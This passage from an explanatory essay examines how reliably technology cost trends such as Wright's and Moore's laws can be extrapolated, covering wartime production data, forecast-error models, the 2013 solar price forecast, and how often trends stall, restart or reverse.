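This equals the true learning effect, −b, only if a is zero. Suppose a and d are both 0.05, ε is 1, and b is zero, so that production has no effect on cost. Costs then fall at 0.05 a year and production grows at 0.10. The measured exponent is −0.5, which looks like a learning rate of 29 percent. A government that trusted this number and paid to raise production growth to 0.20 would expect costs to fall at 0.10 a year, but they would still fall at 0.05.

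Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies that improved significantly in cost and performance without being produced commercially. They attribute the progress to deliberate research and development, in which engineers created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. Cumulative sales can't explain these improvements, though producers may still learn from production once a product is on the market. Lafond and colleagues also mention a 2016 study by Magee's group in which costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. This supports Moore's law, although the study measured experience by yearly patents rather than by production.

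Terzi and Nicoli's launch data show another reason an industry's learning curve may not reflect learning. Before 1995, individual rocket families became more expensive on average, and the overall cost fell only because more of the payload moved to cheaper rockets. Since then, rocket families have become cheaper too, but the shift of payload to cheaper families has still lowered the overall cost more. Within a family, cost fell by about 6 percent with each doubling of cumulative payload, compared with 21 percent across the industry. A subsidy for more launches of an existing rocket might therefore reduce costs much less than the industry curve suggests.

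### The wartime experiment

To measure how much production lowers costs, researchers need production to change for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production during the Second World War, when the armed forces ordered what they needed to fight and officials cared more about speed than price. Output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production did not just rise in step with time.

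For example, Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 vehicles a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. This fits Wright's law better than Goddard's formula, which implies that costs should have risen when production dropped. An earlier study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber had found that productivity stopped improving when output fell, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find this pattern across their data.

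They assembled three datasets and estimated the effect of cumulative production, first alone and then alongside a time trend (a steady decline unrelated to the product's own output). The table gives their estimates as falls per doubling of cumulative production.

| Data | Series | Fall per doubling, without time trend | Fall per doubling, with time trend | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
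| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by military branch | 7 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Leaving out time exaggerated the estimated effect of production in all three datasets, and nearly doubled it in two of them, but some effect remained with time included. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally to the fall in wartime costs.

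The exact split is less certain. In the contract prices, the effect of production is not statistically significant once the estimate includes time, and it disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The labour data give more stable results, but labour per unit fell much faster than total cost in the other datasets. This may be because most of the labour data concern aircraft, which improved quickly, or because factories replaced workers with machines, which cuts labour more than cost. The estimates also depend on assumptions about how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tried many such assumptions and found that the share due to time could not plausibly exceed about 70 percent.

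The study had no monthly data on research spending for individual products, so it could not separate the effect of learning on the factory floor from that of research that grew alongside production. The effect of experience also varied greatly between products. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, whereas most long technology trends involve a succession of new ones.

With those reservations, the wartime shares give a rough estimate of how fast solar module costs might fall if growth in cumulative production slowed from 0.318 to 0.10 a year. If a third of the past decline in costs came with time and the rest with production, costs would fall by about 6 percent a year. If 60 percent came with time, they would fall by about 8 percent. Both figures lie between the 4 percent implied by Wright's law and the 11 percent implied by Moore's.

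## How far ahead can a trend be trusted?

A forecast from Moore's law or Wright's law is a single number, with no indication of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for how large the errors of a Moore's law forecast should be at any horizon, and tested it with hindcasts. These tests are also direct evidence about how long trends last, because if progress usually slows down, forecasts that assume it will continue at its past rate will tend to be too optimistic.

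### A random walk with drift

The usual way to apply Moore's law is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs. Departures from the line then count as temporary, so if a product is unusually expensive this year, the forecaster expects its cost to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead treat the cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the previous year ended:

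y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, and n(t) is the random shock in year t. The shocks follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility.

Suppose a product costs $100 and has a drift of −0.10. Without shocks, it costs $90 after one year and $82 after two. With a shock of +0.15 in the first year, the cost rises to $105. If no other shock follows, it falls to $95 in the second year and stays 16 percent above the original path from then on. Later shocks may raise or lower the cost, but their effects add to that of the first shock, and the cost has no tendency to return to its original path.

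Farmer and Lafond forecast costs by starting from the latest cost and extending the average of the last m yearly changes. That average equals the total change over those years divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last costs. An unusually cheap or expensive year at either end skews the whole forecast. Even so, this method was more accurate on average than a fitted line, especially at short horizons.

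### How the error grows

The forecast can go wrong because new shocks arrive after the forecast date, and because the forecaster has misjudged the drift. If shocks are independent, each future year adds K² to the variance of the error (its standard deviation squared), which makes K²τ over a horizon of τ years. The estimate of the drift has a variance of K²/m. An error in the drift counts again in every year of the forecast, so after τ years it contributes K²τ²/m. Together these give

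expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The two parts are equal when the horizon is as long as the window of past data. Future shocks contribute more error at shorter horizons, and misjudging the drift contributes more at longer ones. With five past changes and a horizon of 20 years, the shock term τ is 20 and the drift term τ²/m is 80, so four fifths of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the drift. With 33 past changes, the drift term falls to about 12, which is less than the shock term.

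The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility from the same few years. Relative to that estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5 but only about 1.07 when m is 33.

In real data, a year with a bad shock is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore extended the model:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t − 1),

where v(t) is the year's new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that repeats. They settled on θ = 0.63. In the example above, the shock of 0.15 then brings a further 0.09 in the second year, so the product still costs about $105, which is 28 percent above the original path. Part of this correlation may come from the way statisticians compile the data. Each yearly figure is often an average over the year, and averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes resemble each other.

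Correlated shocks widen the range of likely outcomes because they reinforce one another more often than they cancel out. The formula becomes

expected squared error = K²/(1 + θ²) · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)].

For long windows and horizons, Lafond and colleagues give a simpler approximation, which multiplies the earlier formula by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63 this factor is 1.9, so the squared error nearly doubles and the standard deviation grows by about 38 percent.

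The table applies the full formula to a technology with a volatility of 0.15, the figure for solar modules. It assumes the forecaster knows the volatility. An entry of 2 means that a cost one standard deviation from the forecast is double or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | m = 5, independent shocks | m = 5, correlated shocks | m = 33, independent shocks | m = 33, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
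| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The future cost of a fast-improving technology is therefore harder to forecast, but it is more likely to be lower than today's. For a technology with 33 past changes and a volatility that follows this relationship, improving at 0.50 a year, a ten-year cost forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of 7, but the chance that the cost will not have fallen at all is only about half a percent. At 0.02 a year, the typical error is just 19 percent, but the chance of no fall is about 12 percent.

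### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond based each hindcast on six years of costs, which give five yearly changes (m = 5). Such a short window produces poor forecasts, but it let them make 8,212 forecasts from the 53 improving technologies, or 6,391 with the 20-year limit on horizons. They divided each forecast error by the technology's estimated volatility before pooling the errors.

Many of these hindcasts overlap. Forecasts for 2000 made in 1990 and 1991, for example, share nine years of shocks, so there were far fewer than 6,391 independent tests. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated datasets with the same number of technologies and the same record lengths as the real one. They ran the same hindcasts on each simulated dataset to see how much the results would vary by chance if the model were true.

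The average squared error grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the model predicted. With independent shocks, however, the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. With θ = 0.63, its predictions matched well at almost every horizon, and the errors were spread around the forecasts much as it predicted. Simulated errors departed from the predicted distribution by more than the real ones did in 16 to 21 percent of cases, depending on the measure of departure, so Farmer and Lafond had no reason to reject the model.

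The fit is good partly because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the size of the errors. When they estimated θ from the technologies' own records, the average was only about 0.25, a value that the test of the distribution rejected. They consider such estimates unreliable in short series and leave open whether their model is correctly specified. Still, adjusting θ alone could not have made the predictions fit at 20 different horizons if the errors had grown very differently from what the model predicts.

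Farmer and Lafond's experiment with longer windows is better evidence that rates of improvement persist. As they lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they should if each technology's drift and volatility were constant. If rates had changed often, forecasts using only the last few years would have done better. Farmer and Lafond couldn't establish whether even longer windows would help, because less than a third of the technologies had enough data.

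### Slower progress at long horizons

A forecast can have the right range and still err more often on one side. If trends tended to slow down, actual costs would usually be higher than forecast. Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias in either direction for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

This is the closest their study comes to measuring how long trends persist, and it supports more confidence in the next decade than in the one after. But the evidence on long horizons is limited. Judging by the record lengths Farmer and Lafond list, only 20 of the 53 technologies can supply even one forecast 12 years ahead, and only nine reach 20 years: transistors, memory chips, solar modules, concentrating solar power, geothermal electricity, milk, polystyrene, primary aluminium and primary magnesium. In a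 group this small, a few slowdowns could produce the bias, or it could be larger than it appears because a few technologies happened to speed up.

The hindcasts showed no significant bias before year 12, but the forecasts may still have been biased. Selecting technologies by their whole records removed some of the worst failures, so the true tendency to slow down is probably stronger than the hindcasts suggest.

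The selection matters even more if most products never improve. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the "vast majority" of technologies and fallen exponentially for a select group. They put fossil fuels in the larger group, along with carbon capture and storage, whose costs have not declined in 50 years of commercial use. They use a different model for coal, oil and gas, because over periods longer than about a decade the prices tend to return towards their long-run average. Under that model, a run of falling oil prices is a reason to expect a rise. A forecaster therefore has to judge which group a product belongs to before extending its trend.

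### Trend breaks inside the errors

Farmer and Lafond did not model trend breaks, although they saw several clear examples in their data. Breaks after the forecast date make forecasts worse, so the measured errors include their effect. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are "not so large and so common" as to override their ability to forecast. This conclusion describes the combined effect of breaks on forecasts, but doesn't give the number of breaks or a way to calculate their hazard rate.

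When forecast errors are this large, a technology can stop improving without producing an unusual error. Suppose a technology with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 costs $100 and stops improving on the day of the forecast. Ten years later it still costs $100, while the forecast was $37, an error of 1.0 in logarithms. With m = 5 and correlated shocks, the standard deviation of a ten-year forecast is 1.07, so the error is less than one standard deviation. With 33 past changes, the standard deviation is 0.73, and the error is still well within the 95 percent range.

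A stop would be much easier to notice for transistors, which have a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. After ten years the forecast would be too low by a factor of about 150, which is almost three standard deviations even with m = 5. But most of the 53 technologies improve much more slowly than transistors, so the good fit is compatible with a fair number of long plateaus among them.

Breaks may also help explain why matching the errors took a θ of 0.63 when the estimate from the records was about 0.25. If a technology's drift changes for several years, its costs will be above or below the forecast year after year, much as they would be with strongly correlated shocks. Drift can have changed only to a limited extent, though. Farmer and Lafond point out that a drift that keeps changing can easily make squared errors grow faster than τ², and they found no sign of such growth.

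### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond also made a real forecast of the price of solar modules from 2013 to 2030. They started from a price of $0.82 per watt and used a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and all 33 yearly changes in their data.

For 2030 the horizon is 17 years, so the expected change in the logarithm of the price is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7, and the central forecast is $0.82 × exp(−1.7), or 15 cents. The uncertainty depends on τ + τ²/m, which is 17 + 289/33 = 25.8. With independent shocks the standard deviation would be 0.15 × √25.8 = 0.76, but the full formula with θ = 0.63 raises it to 1.03. A price that had not fallen at all since 2013 would be 1.7/1.03 = 1.65 standard deviations above the central forecast. The chance of a price at least that high is 5 percent, the figure that Farmer and Lafond published. With independent shocks it would be a little over 1 percent.

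Small differences in the drift add up over such a period. Lafond and colleagues estimated a drift of −0.121 from a longer record. That drift would have given a 2030 price of 10 cents instead of 15 from the same starting price.

The same method gives forecasts for earlier years, in 2013 dollars per watt:

| Year | Central forecast | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.45 | $0.16 to $1.27 |
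| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.23 |
| 2026 | $0.22 | $0.04 to $1.21 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

Prices have so far fallen at least as fast as the central forecast. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives a 2019 price of $0.38, or roughly $0.34 in 2013 dollars, which is about a quarter below the forecast. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* reports that the global average module price has fallen by 75 percent since 2017. The forecast's drift of −0.10 implies a fall of 55 percent over eight years or 59 percent over nine.

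The cost of complete solar plants sets an upper limit on recent module prices. According to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*, the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) put the average installed cost in 2025 at $667 per kilowatt, or 67 cents per watt. An entire plant thus cost less per watt than the modules alone had in 2013, even before adjusting for inflation. In the 5 percent scenario, modules would cost more per watt in 2030 than whole plants did in 2025.

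These comparisons mix several price series. For example, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) uses Farmer and Lafond's data only for 2004 to 2009, then switches to benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. Some of the recent fall in prices also reflects a glut rather than better technology. Jäger-Waldau estimates in *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) that at the end of 2025 the world's factories could make 1,635 gigawatts of modules a year, while solar cell production that year was about 878 gigawatts. The oversupply pushed module prices down, so they may have fallen further than production costs.

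PV Tech reports that solar module prices dropped sharply between 2022 and 2025, then stayed fairly stable until the first quarter of 2026. In 2025, the installed cost of solar plants still fell by 6 percent, but IRENA's estimate of the cost of their electricity rose slightly, from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour. In IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) write that solar and onshore wind costs have "begun to stabilise" and expect slower declines up to 2035. This would fit the tendency for progress to slow at long horizons, but a year or so of stable prices is too short to count as a plateau.

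The solar forecast has held up well, but this is a weak test of the method. For 2026, the top of the 95 percent range is 29 times the bottom, so almost any plausible price would have fallen inside it. Solar power was also already a famous success in 2013. The hindcasts are better evidence because they cover many technologies that received little attention.

### Trend models against experts

The main alternative to extending a trend is to ask experts, who may know about a new factory or a looming shortage before it affects prices. Meng and colleagues compared the two methods for six energy technologies. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study, the forecasts covered ten years at most, and the four trend models' central forecasts were closer to the actual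 cost than the experts' in five of the six cases.

The actual cost was also much more likely to fall between a model's 5th and 95th percentiles than between the experts', so the experts were overconfident as well as less accurate. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts for 2030, where experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

For five of the six technologies, the central forecasts were too high whichever method produced them. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. If so, one wave of support for clean energy made many forecasts wrong in the same direction, and the six technologies count as fewer than six independent cases. Laura Diaz Anadon, the study's senior researcher, cautioned that it covered one period and a set of related technologies. The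 result shows that progress can also become faster than the trend, which readers might forget because of the slight bias in Farmer and Lafond's long forecasts.

Way and colleagues compared actual solar costs with projections from the large models that inform climate policy. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but the actual fall was 15 percent a year. Over ten years, a cost of $100 would fall to $77 at the average projected rate and to $20 at the actual rate.

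This was not a failure of trend extrapolation. Many of the models contained Wright's law, but the modellers had combined it with limits on how fast solar power could spread and with "floor costs" below which the price could never fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors and leave them out of their own forecasts. They also note that the modellers offered their figures as projections under given assumptions, not as predictions.

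In Way and colleagues' own hindcasts for solar power, wind power and batteries, most later costs were inside the 95 percent range. The forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, were less accurate because the record was short and volatile. As in most tests of Wright's law, the hindcasts used actual later deployment as an input. Way and colleagues had also picked technologies with strong records of progress, so the results are weak evidence of how often a promising trend fails.

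Experts have also been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Extending the historical trend would have predicted rising costs.

Later checks have mostly found that experts and published projections were too pessimistic about clean energy costs. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* compares expert surveys from 2015 and 2020. Wind energy costs fell far more in those five years than the experts had predicted in 2015, and the experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be half what the 2015 survey had suggested. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that recent studies still find many projections too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

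Experts may do better if forecasters ask them about the technology itself instead of its future cost. In a 2024 study, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate a design's complexity and need for customisation. They then converted the ratings into learning rates, using the records of earlier technologies with similar traits. When they checked the method on concentrating solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, their projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The method could help with new technologies that have no long record to extend, but it still needs testing on technologies that disappointed, because all three in the check are well-known successes.

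## How often do trends stop, and for how long?

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a catalogue by Jeffrey Heninger, comes closest to a direct count of stopped trends, which hindcasts can't provide. Heninger took 11 long data series and judged by eye, without statistical analysis, where progress stopped and restarted. He counted 23 periods of progress, lasting 5 to 78 years (20 on average), and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years (21 on average).

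### Eleven series and eighteen stops

Three of the series are averages of physical performance for tractors, locomotives and steam power plants, which Devendra Sahal published in 1981. The other eight are records, such as the fastest car or the tallest structure, and come from AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden jumps in technology. None of the series measures unit cost. In the table, a plus sign marks a plateau that lasted until the end of the data.

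| Metric | Years covered | Year progress stopped (length of plateau in years) |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor fuel efficiency | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30+) |
| Locomotive pulling force | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Steam plant efficiency | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10+) |
| Manned altitude | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53+) |
| Land speed | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27+) |
| Structure height | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
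| Superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20), both slowdowns rather than stops |
| Light intensity | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Fibre-optic bandwidth × distance | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

The land speed record improved in three bursts, from 1898 to 1909, from 1921 to 1939 and from 1963 to 1970. It improved during only 36 years of a century, and each stall was longer than the one before. The longest period of progress in the catalogue was in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which any of them worked rose for 78 years, then stayed the same from 1988 to 2015.

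Very fast progress can stop abruptly. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in the 16 years up to 1976, doubling it about every six months. The maximum then didn't increase for 19 years. The average fuel efficiency of tractors improved until 1940 and was no better 30 years later. One explanation that AI Impacts suggests for such cases is cheaper fuel, which gives manufacturers less reason to improve efficiency.

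The plateaus total 376 years, about 45 percent of the time covered. By this count, technologies spend almost as much time in plateaus as they do improving.

### A rough hazard rate

The 23 periods of progress add up to about 460 years, and 18 of them ended in a stop, which is a hazard rate of 3.9 percent a year. If that rate is constant, a trend running today has a 68 percent chance of lasting another ten years and a 46 percent chance of lasting another 20. Half of all trends would stop within about 18 years, and the average lifetime would be about 26 years (460/18). This is longer than the periods' 20-year average because five of them had not stopped when their data ended.

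The calculation assumes that all technologies have the same hazard, at every age and in every decade, and that the stops are independent. Even if those assumptions were true, 18 stops would be too few to estimate the hazard precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.3 to 6.2 percent a year, which gives a ten-year survival rate between 54 and 79 percent.

Eight of the 18 stops began between 1933 and 1943, so the stops were clearly not independent. AI Impacts points out that several plateaus fell during the Second World War, when research priorities changed drastically. The Depression may have contributed too. A forecaster who expects no comparable upheaval could reasonably use a lower rate, though it is hard to rule one out over 20 or 30 years.

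Small changes in the counting rules also affect these estimates. If the two accelerator slowdowns count as continued progress, there are 16 stops in about 485 years, which lowers the hazard to 3.3 percent and raises ten-year survival to 72 percent. No period of progress in the catalogue is shorter than five years, presumably because a shorter one would be hard to recognize as a trend. If so, the first five years of each period could not have contained a stop and shouldn't count as years at risk. Excluding them raises the hazard for a trend that has already run for five years to about 5.2 percent and lowers its chance of lasting another ten to 59 percent.

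A hazard of around 4 percent a year is compatible with the hindcasts of Farmer and Lafond, which had no significant bias for horizons of up to 11 years, because it would have produced only a small bias. A trend with this hazard makes, on average, about 8.3 years' worth of progress in the next ten years, even if no stalled trend ever restarts. For a product whose cost falls at a rate of 0.06 a year, ten-year cost forecasts would be about 10 percent too low on average. A typical ten-year forecast for such a product, made from five yearly changes, is off by about 60 percent. With only a few dozen technologies, a bias of 10 percent would be difficult to detect among errors that large.

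### Which way the estimate is biased

Several features of the catalogue probably make stops look more common than they are. Eight of the series come from a search for sudden jumps, and a jump stands out most when it follows a long flat stretch. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* raised this objection to lessons drawn from the same search, citing computers, guns and cell phones as important technologies that developed without jumps.

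Unlike an average, a record stays flat until somebody breaks it, even if ordinary products are improving every year. It may stand because nobody wants to break it, including when engineers could do so. Few people need a faster land speed car, a taller mast or a longer journey away from Earth, whereas millions of customers want cheaper chemicals or computers. Commercially valuable trends may therefore stop less often than the trends in this list.

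Other features make stops look rarer than they are. As with the cost databases, technologies that improved for a few years and then disappeared are missing. For structure height and light intensity, AI Impacts also started counting where a clear trend began, leaving out the sparse earlier data, which show none. This is a sensible way to measure how long progress lasts once it is under way, but it excludes any earlier stagnation.

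Judging by eye could bias the estimate either way. One person may see a plateau where another sees slow progress, and the choice of scale can make the same stretch look flat or sloping. We don't know how large these biases are, so the 4 percent is best read as "a few percent a year". Even so, the estimate makes it unlikely that established trends almost never stop, or that they usually stop within a few years.

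### When a stall is normal

How often trends stop depends heavily on how long a stall must last to count as a stop. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) covers technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. It records the performance of the best product on the market each year and counts any improvement, however small, as a step. Its model describes each technology as a series of steps separated by periods without improvement.

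The average wait between improvements ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to 19.7 years for incandescent light bulbs. In 12 of the 25 technologies, it was five years or more. A five-year stall in one of these 12 is normal and gives little evidence about whether the longer trend has ended, but in magnetic storage it would be extraordinary. Counting every five-year stall as a stop would therefore produce many stops in lighting that might just be normal waits.

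Waits were common enough to make short exponential forecasts inaccurate. Sood and colleagues used data up to 2004 to predict performance from 2005 to 2009. An exponential curve had a median error of 0.45, compared with 0.24 for assuming no change. Adding information such as the number of competing technologies reduced the exponential's error to 0.30, which was still worse than assuming no change. The step-and-wait model had the lowest errors, at 0.20 without the extra information and 0.13 with it.

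The sample covered a single five-year period and included technologies near the end of their commercial lives, such as dot matrix printers and cathode-ray monitors. The metric was also the best product's performance on one attribute, which can't improve until a better product goes on sale, whereas the average cost of making something can fall a little every year. The result is a good reason not to expect smooth progress in product specifications, but it doesn't overturn the evidence from unit costs.

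Electronic components show much the same pattern. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors and examined 29 capabilities in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They looked for runs of one or more consecutive years in which the leading products improved by more than about 26 percent a year. Of the 63 runs they found, 49 lasted a single year. So what looks like 20 years of progress may be a few years of rapid improvement with little change in between.

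### Progress at a changing rate

In the AI Impacts catalogue, a period of progress continues as long as the metric visibly improves. The rate can halve or double without ending the period, except in the accelerator series, where a large slowdown also ends it. Trends with a constant rate must be shorter on average, because a lasting slowdown or acceleration ends them too. So if the rest of the estimate is right, their hazard must be higher than 4 percent.

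Kryder's law holds that the density of data on hard drives doubles about every 13 months. Over the whole record that Sood and colleagues examined, magnetic storage took 28 months to double, so the popular figure was either exaggerated or described an unusually fast period. Over ten years, doubling every 13 months multiplies density by 600, while doubling every 28 months multiplies it by about 20. Yet magnetic storage improved more often than any other technology in the study, so on the looser definition its trend was among the most reliable.

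In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues used statistical methods to search cost histories from different technologies and countries for breakpoints, the dates at which the slope changes. They then compared these dates with the stages of each technology's spread. A technology first establishes itself in the formative stage, then its deployment grows at an accelerating pace, and later at a steady one.

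When technologies moved from the formative stage to accelerating growth, yearly cost reductions sped up in 25 of 51 cases, or about half. When they moved from accelerating to steady growth, cost reductions sped up in only 6 of 19. If speeding up and slowing down were equally likely, a result of six or fewer out of 19 would occur about 8 percent of the time. Some of the 19 cases are also the same technology in different countries, so they may not be independent. A slowdown at this second transition is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

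The fall in cost per doubling of production showed no such weakening, and increased in 10 of the 17 cases where Wang and colleagues could compare the two later stages. The likely explanation is that production takes longer to double once deployment stops accelerating. Wright's law implies this kind of slowdown, but Moore's law does not. Military production after the Second World War may be another example. According to Our World in Data, weapons prices fell more slowly after the war, when demand had shrunk.

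### When costs go back up

A record can't fall, so a catalogue made up mostly of records misses trends that end by reversing, as costs can. Coal power in the United States is a well-documented case. The data in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* imply that generating a kilowatt-hour cost about 30 cents in 1902, about 3 cents in 1970 and nearly 5 cents in 2006, all in 2006 dollars. The cost fell by an average of 3.3 percent a year over the 68 years to 1970. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of less than 1 cent for 2006, less than a fifth of the actual cost.

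Several trends made coal power cheaper, and they ended at different times. More than half of the fall in cost came from thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity. It rose from under 3 percent in the earliest plants to more than 30 percent, then levelled off around 1960. The steam temperatures and pressures in a typical modern design set a theoretical limit of about 46 percent. Losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce this by about three-tenths, to 32 percent. Raising the limit further brought rapidly diminishing returns.

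Construction costs per kilowatt fell by about 80 percent between 1908 and 1970, then doubled by 1987. The cost of fuel per kilowatt-hour also rose, by 70 percent between 1970 and 1974, partly because the 1973 oil embargo pushed up the prices of coal and gas as well as oil. Efficiency was no longer improving, so nothing offset the increase.

Pollution rules explain some of the rise in construction costs. In an earlier study, the economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose estimated that sulphur scrubbers added about 15 percent to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6 percent, both far short of a doubling. More complex plants also took longer to build, and plants became smaller after 1970, so they lost economies of scale. Joskow and Rose allowed for many such factors but still could not explain a large part of the increase. If the causes of such a well-recorded reversal are still partly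 unknown decades later, forecasters in 1970 had little hope of using them to predict it.

The same data show that censoring shortened one of the plateaus in the AI Impacts catalogue. Steam plant efficiency is flat for ten years from 1960, but only because Sahal's series ends in 1970. The average American coal plant was still at 32 to 34 percent in 2006, so for coal the plateau lasted at least 46 years. Average efficiency in Europe and Japan kept rising over the same period, so a series for either would have shown continued improvement. The American plateau was therefore not simply a limit of the technology. It probably reflected a balance between the price of fuel and the cost of building better plants.

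Nuclear power is a different kind of failure. In the American data that Farmer and Lafond plot, the cost of nuclear electricity varies widely but generally rises, by a factor of two or three, so there was no long decline that could stop. A hazard rate doesn't cover such cases, because it applies only to trends that have started.

### How often progress resumes

Progress resumed before the data ended in 14 of the 18 plateaus. Dividing 14 restarts by 376 plateau years gives a restart rate of 3.7 percent a year, about the same as the rate of stopping. Using the longer record for steam plants lowers the restart rate to 3.4 percent a year.

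These figures are too low for a plateau that has already lasted five years. A stall has to last about five years to count as a plateau, so progress can't restart in the first five years of one. Leaving those years out raises the restart rate from 3.7 to about 4.9 percent a year. A technology that has been stuck for five years would then have about a 40 percent chance of moving again within the next ten, so most such stalls would last more than 15 years in total.

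Gas-discharge lamps, which produce light by passing a current through a gas, are an example of a late recovery. According to Sood and Tellis, these lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, a rival technology that improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas discharge ahead again. A buyer who had written it off after 15 years would have been wrong, despite having good statistical grounds.

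Sahal's idea of "technological guideposts" is one explanation for such recoveries. A guidepost is a basic design that engineers keep refining without changing its essentials. Progress stops when they can get little more out of the design, and resumes when a new one appears. The laser fits this description, since its arrival in 1960 ended a 17-year plateau in light intensity. A stall caused by war can instead end when researchers return to their old work, and one caused by cheap fuel can end when fuel becomes expensive. A stall caused by a hard physical limit may never end.

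Waits may also be getting shorter. Sood and colleagues found that newer technologies improved in larger steps, with shorter waits between them. The average wait was 19.7 years for incandescent bulbs, introduced in 1879, and 2.7 years for wireless data transfer, introduced in 1982. But part of this difference could arise because newer technologies have shorter records. A technology introduced in 1982 and observed until 2009 cannot show a 30-year wait, so recent technologies may not have had their long stalls yet.

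Long forecasts change considerably when stopped trends can restart. With a stopping rate of 3.9 percent a year and a restart rate of 3.7 percent a year, a trend running today has a 46 percent chance of continuing for the next 20 years without stopping. It has about a 60 percent chance of making progress 20 years from now, whether or not it stopped in between.

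## Is progress smooth, or does it come in jumps?

A metric can also jump ahead of its trend. A discontinuity is a sudden advance worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, which published the catalogue of plateaus, spent several years looking for discontinuities, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) summarises the results. It found ten events across 37 trends (38 by the count in the project's tables) that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and five more worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events put a metric at least ten years ahead of its trend, but those trends were too short, sparse or noisy for this to be remarkable.

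### Converting a jump into years

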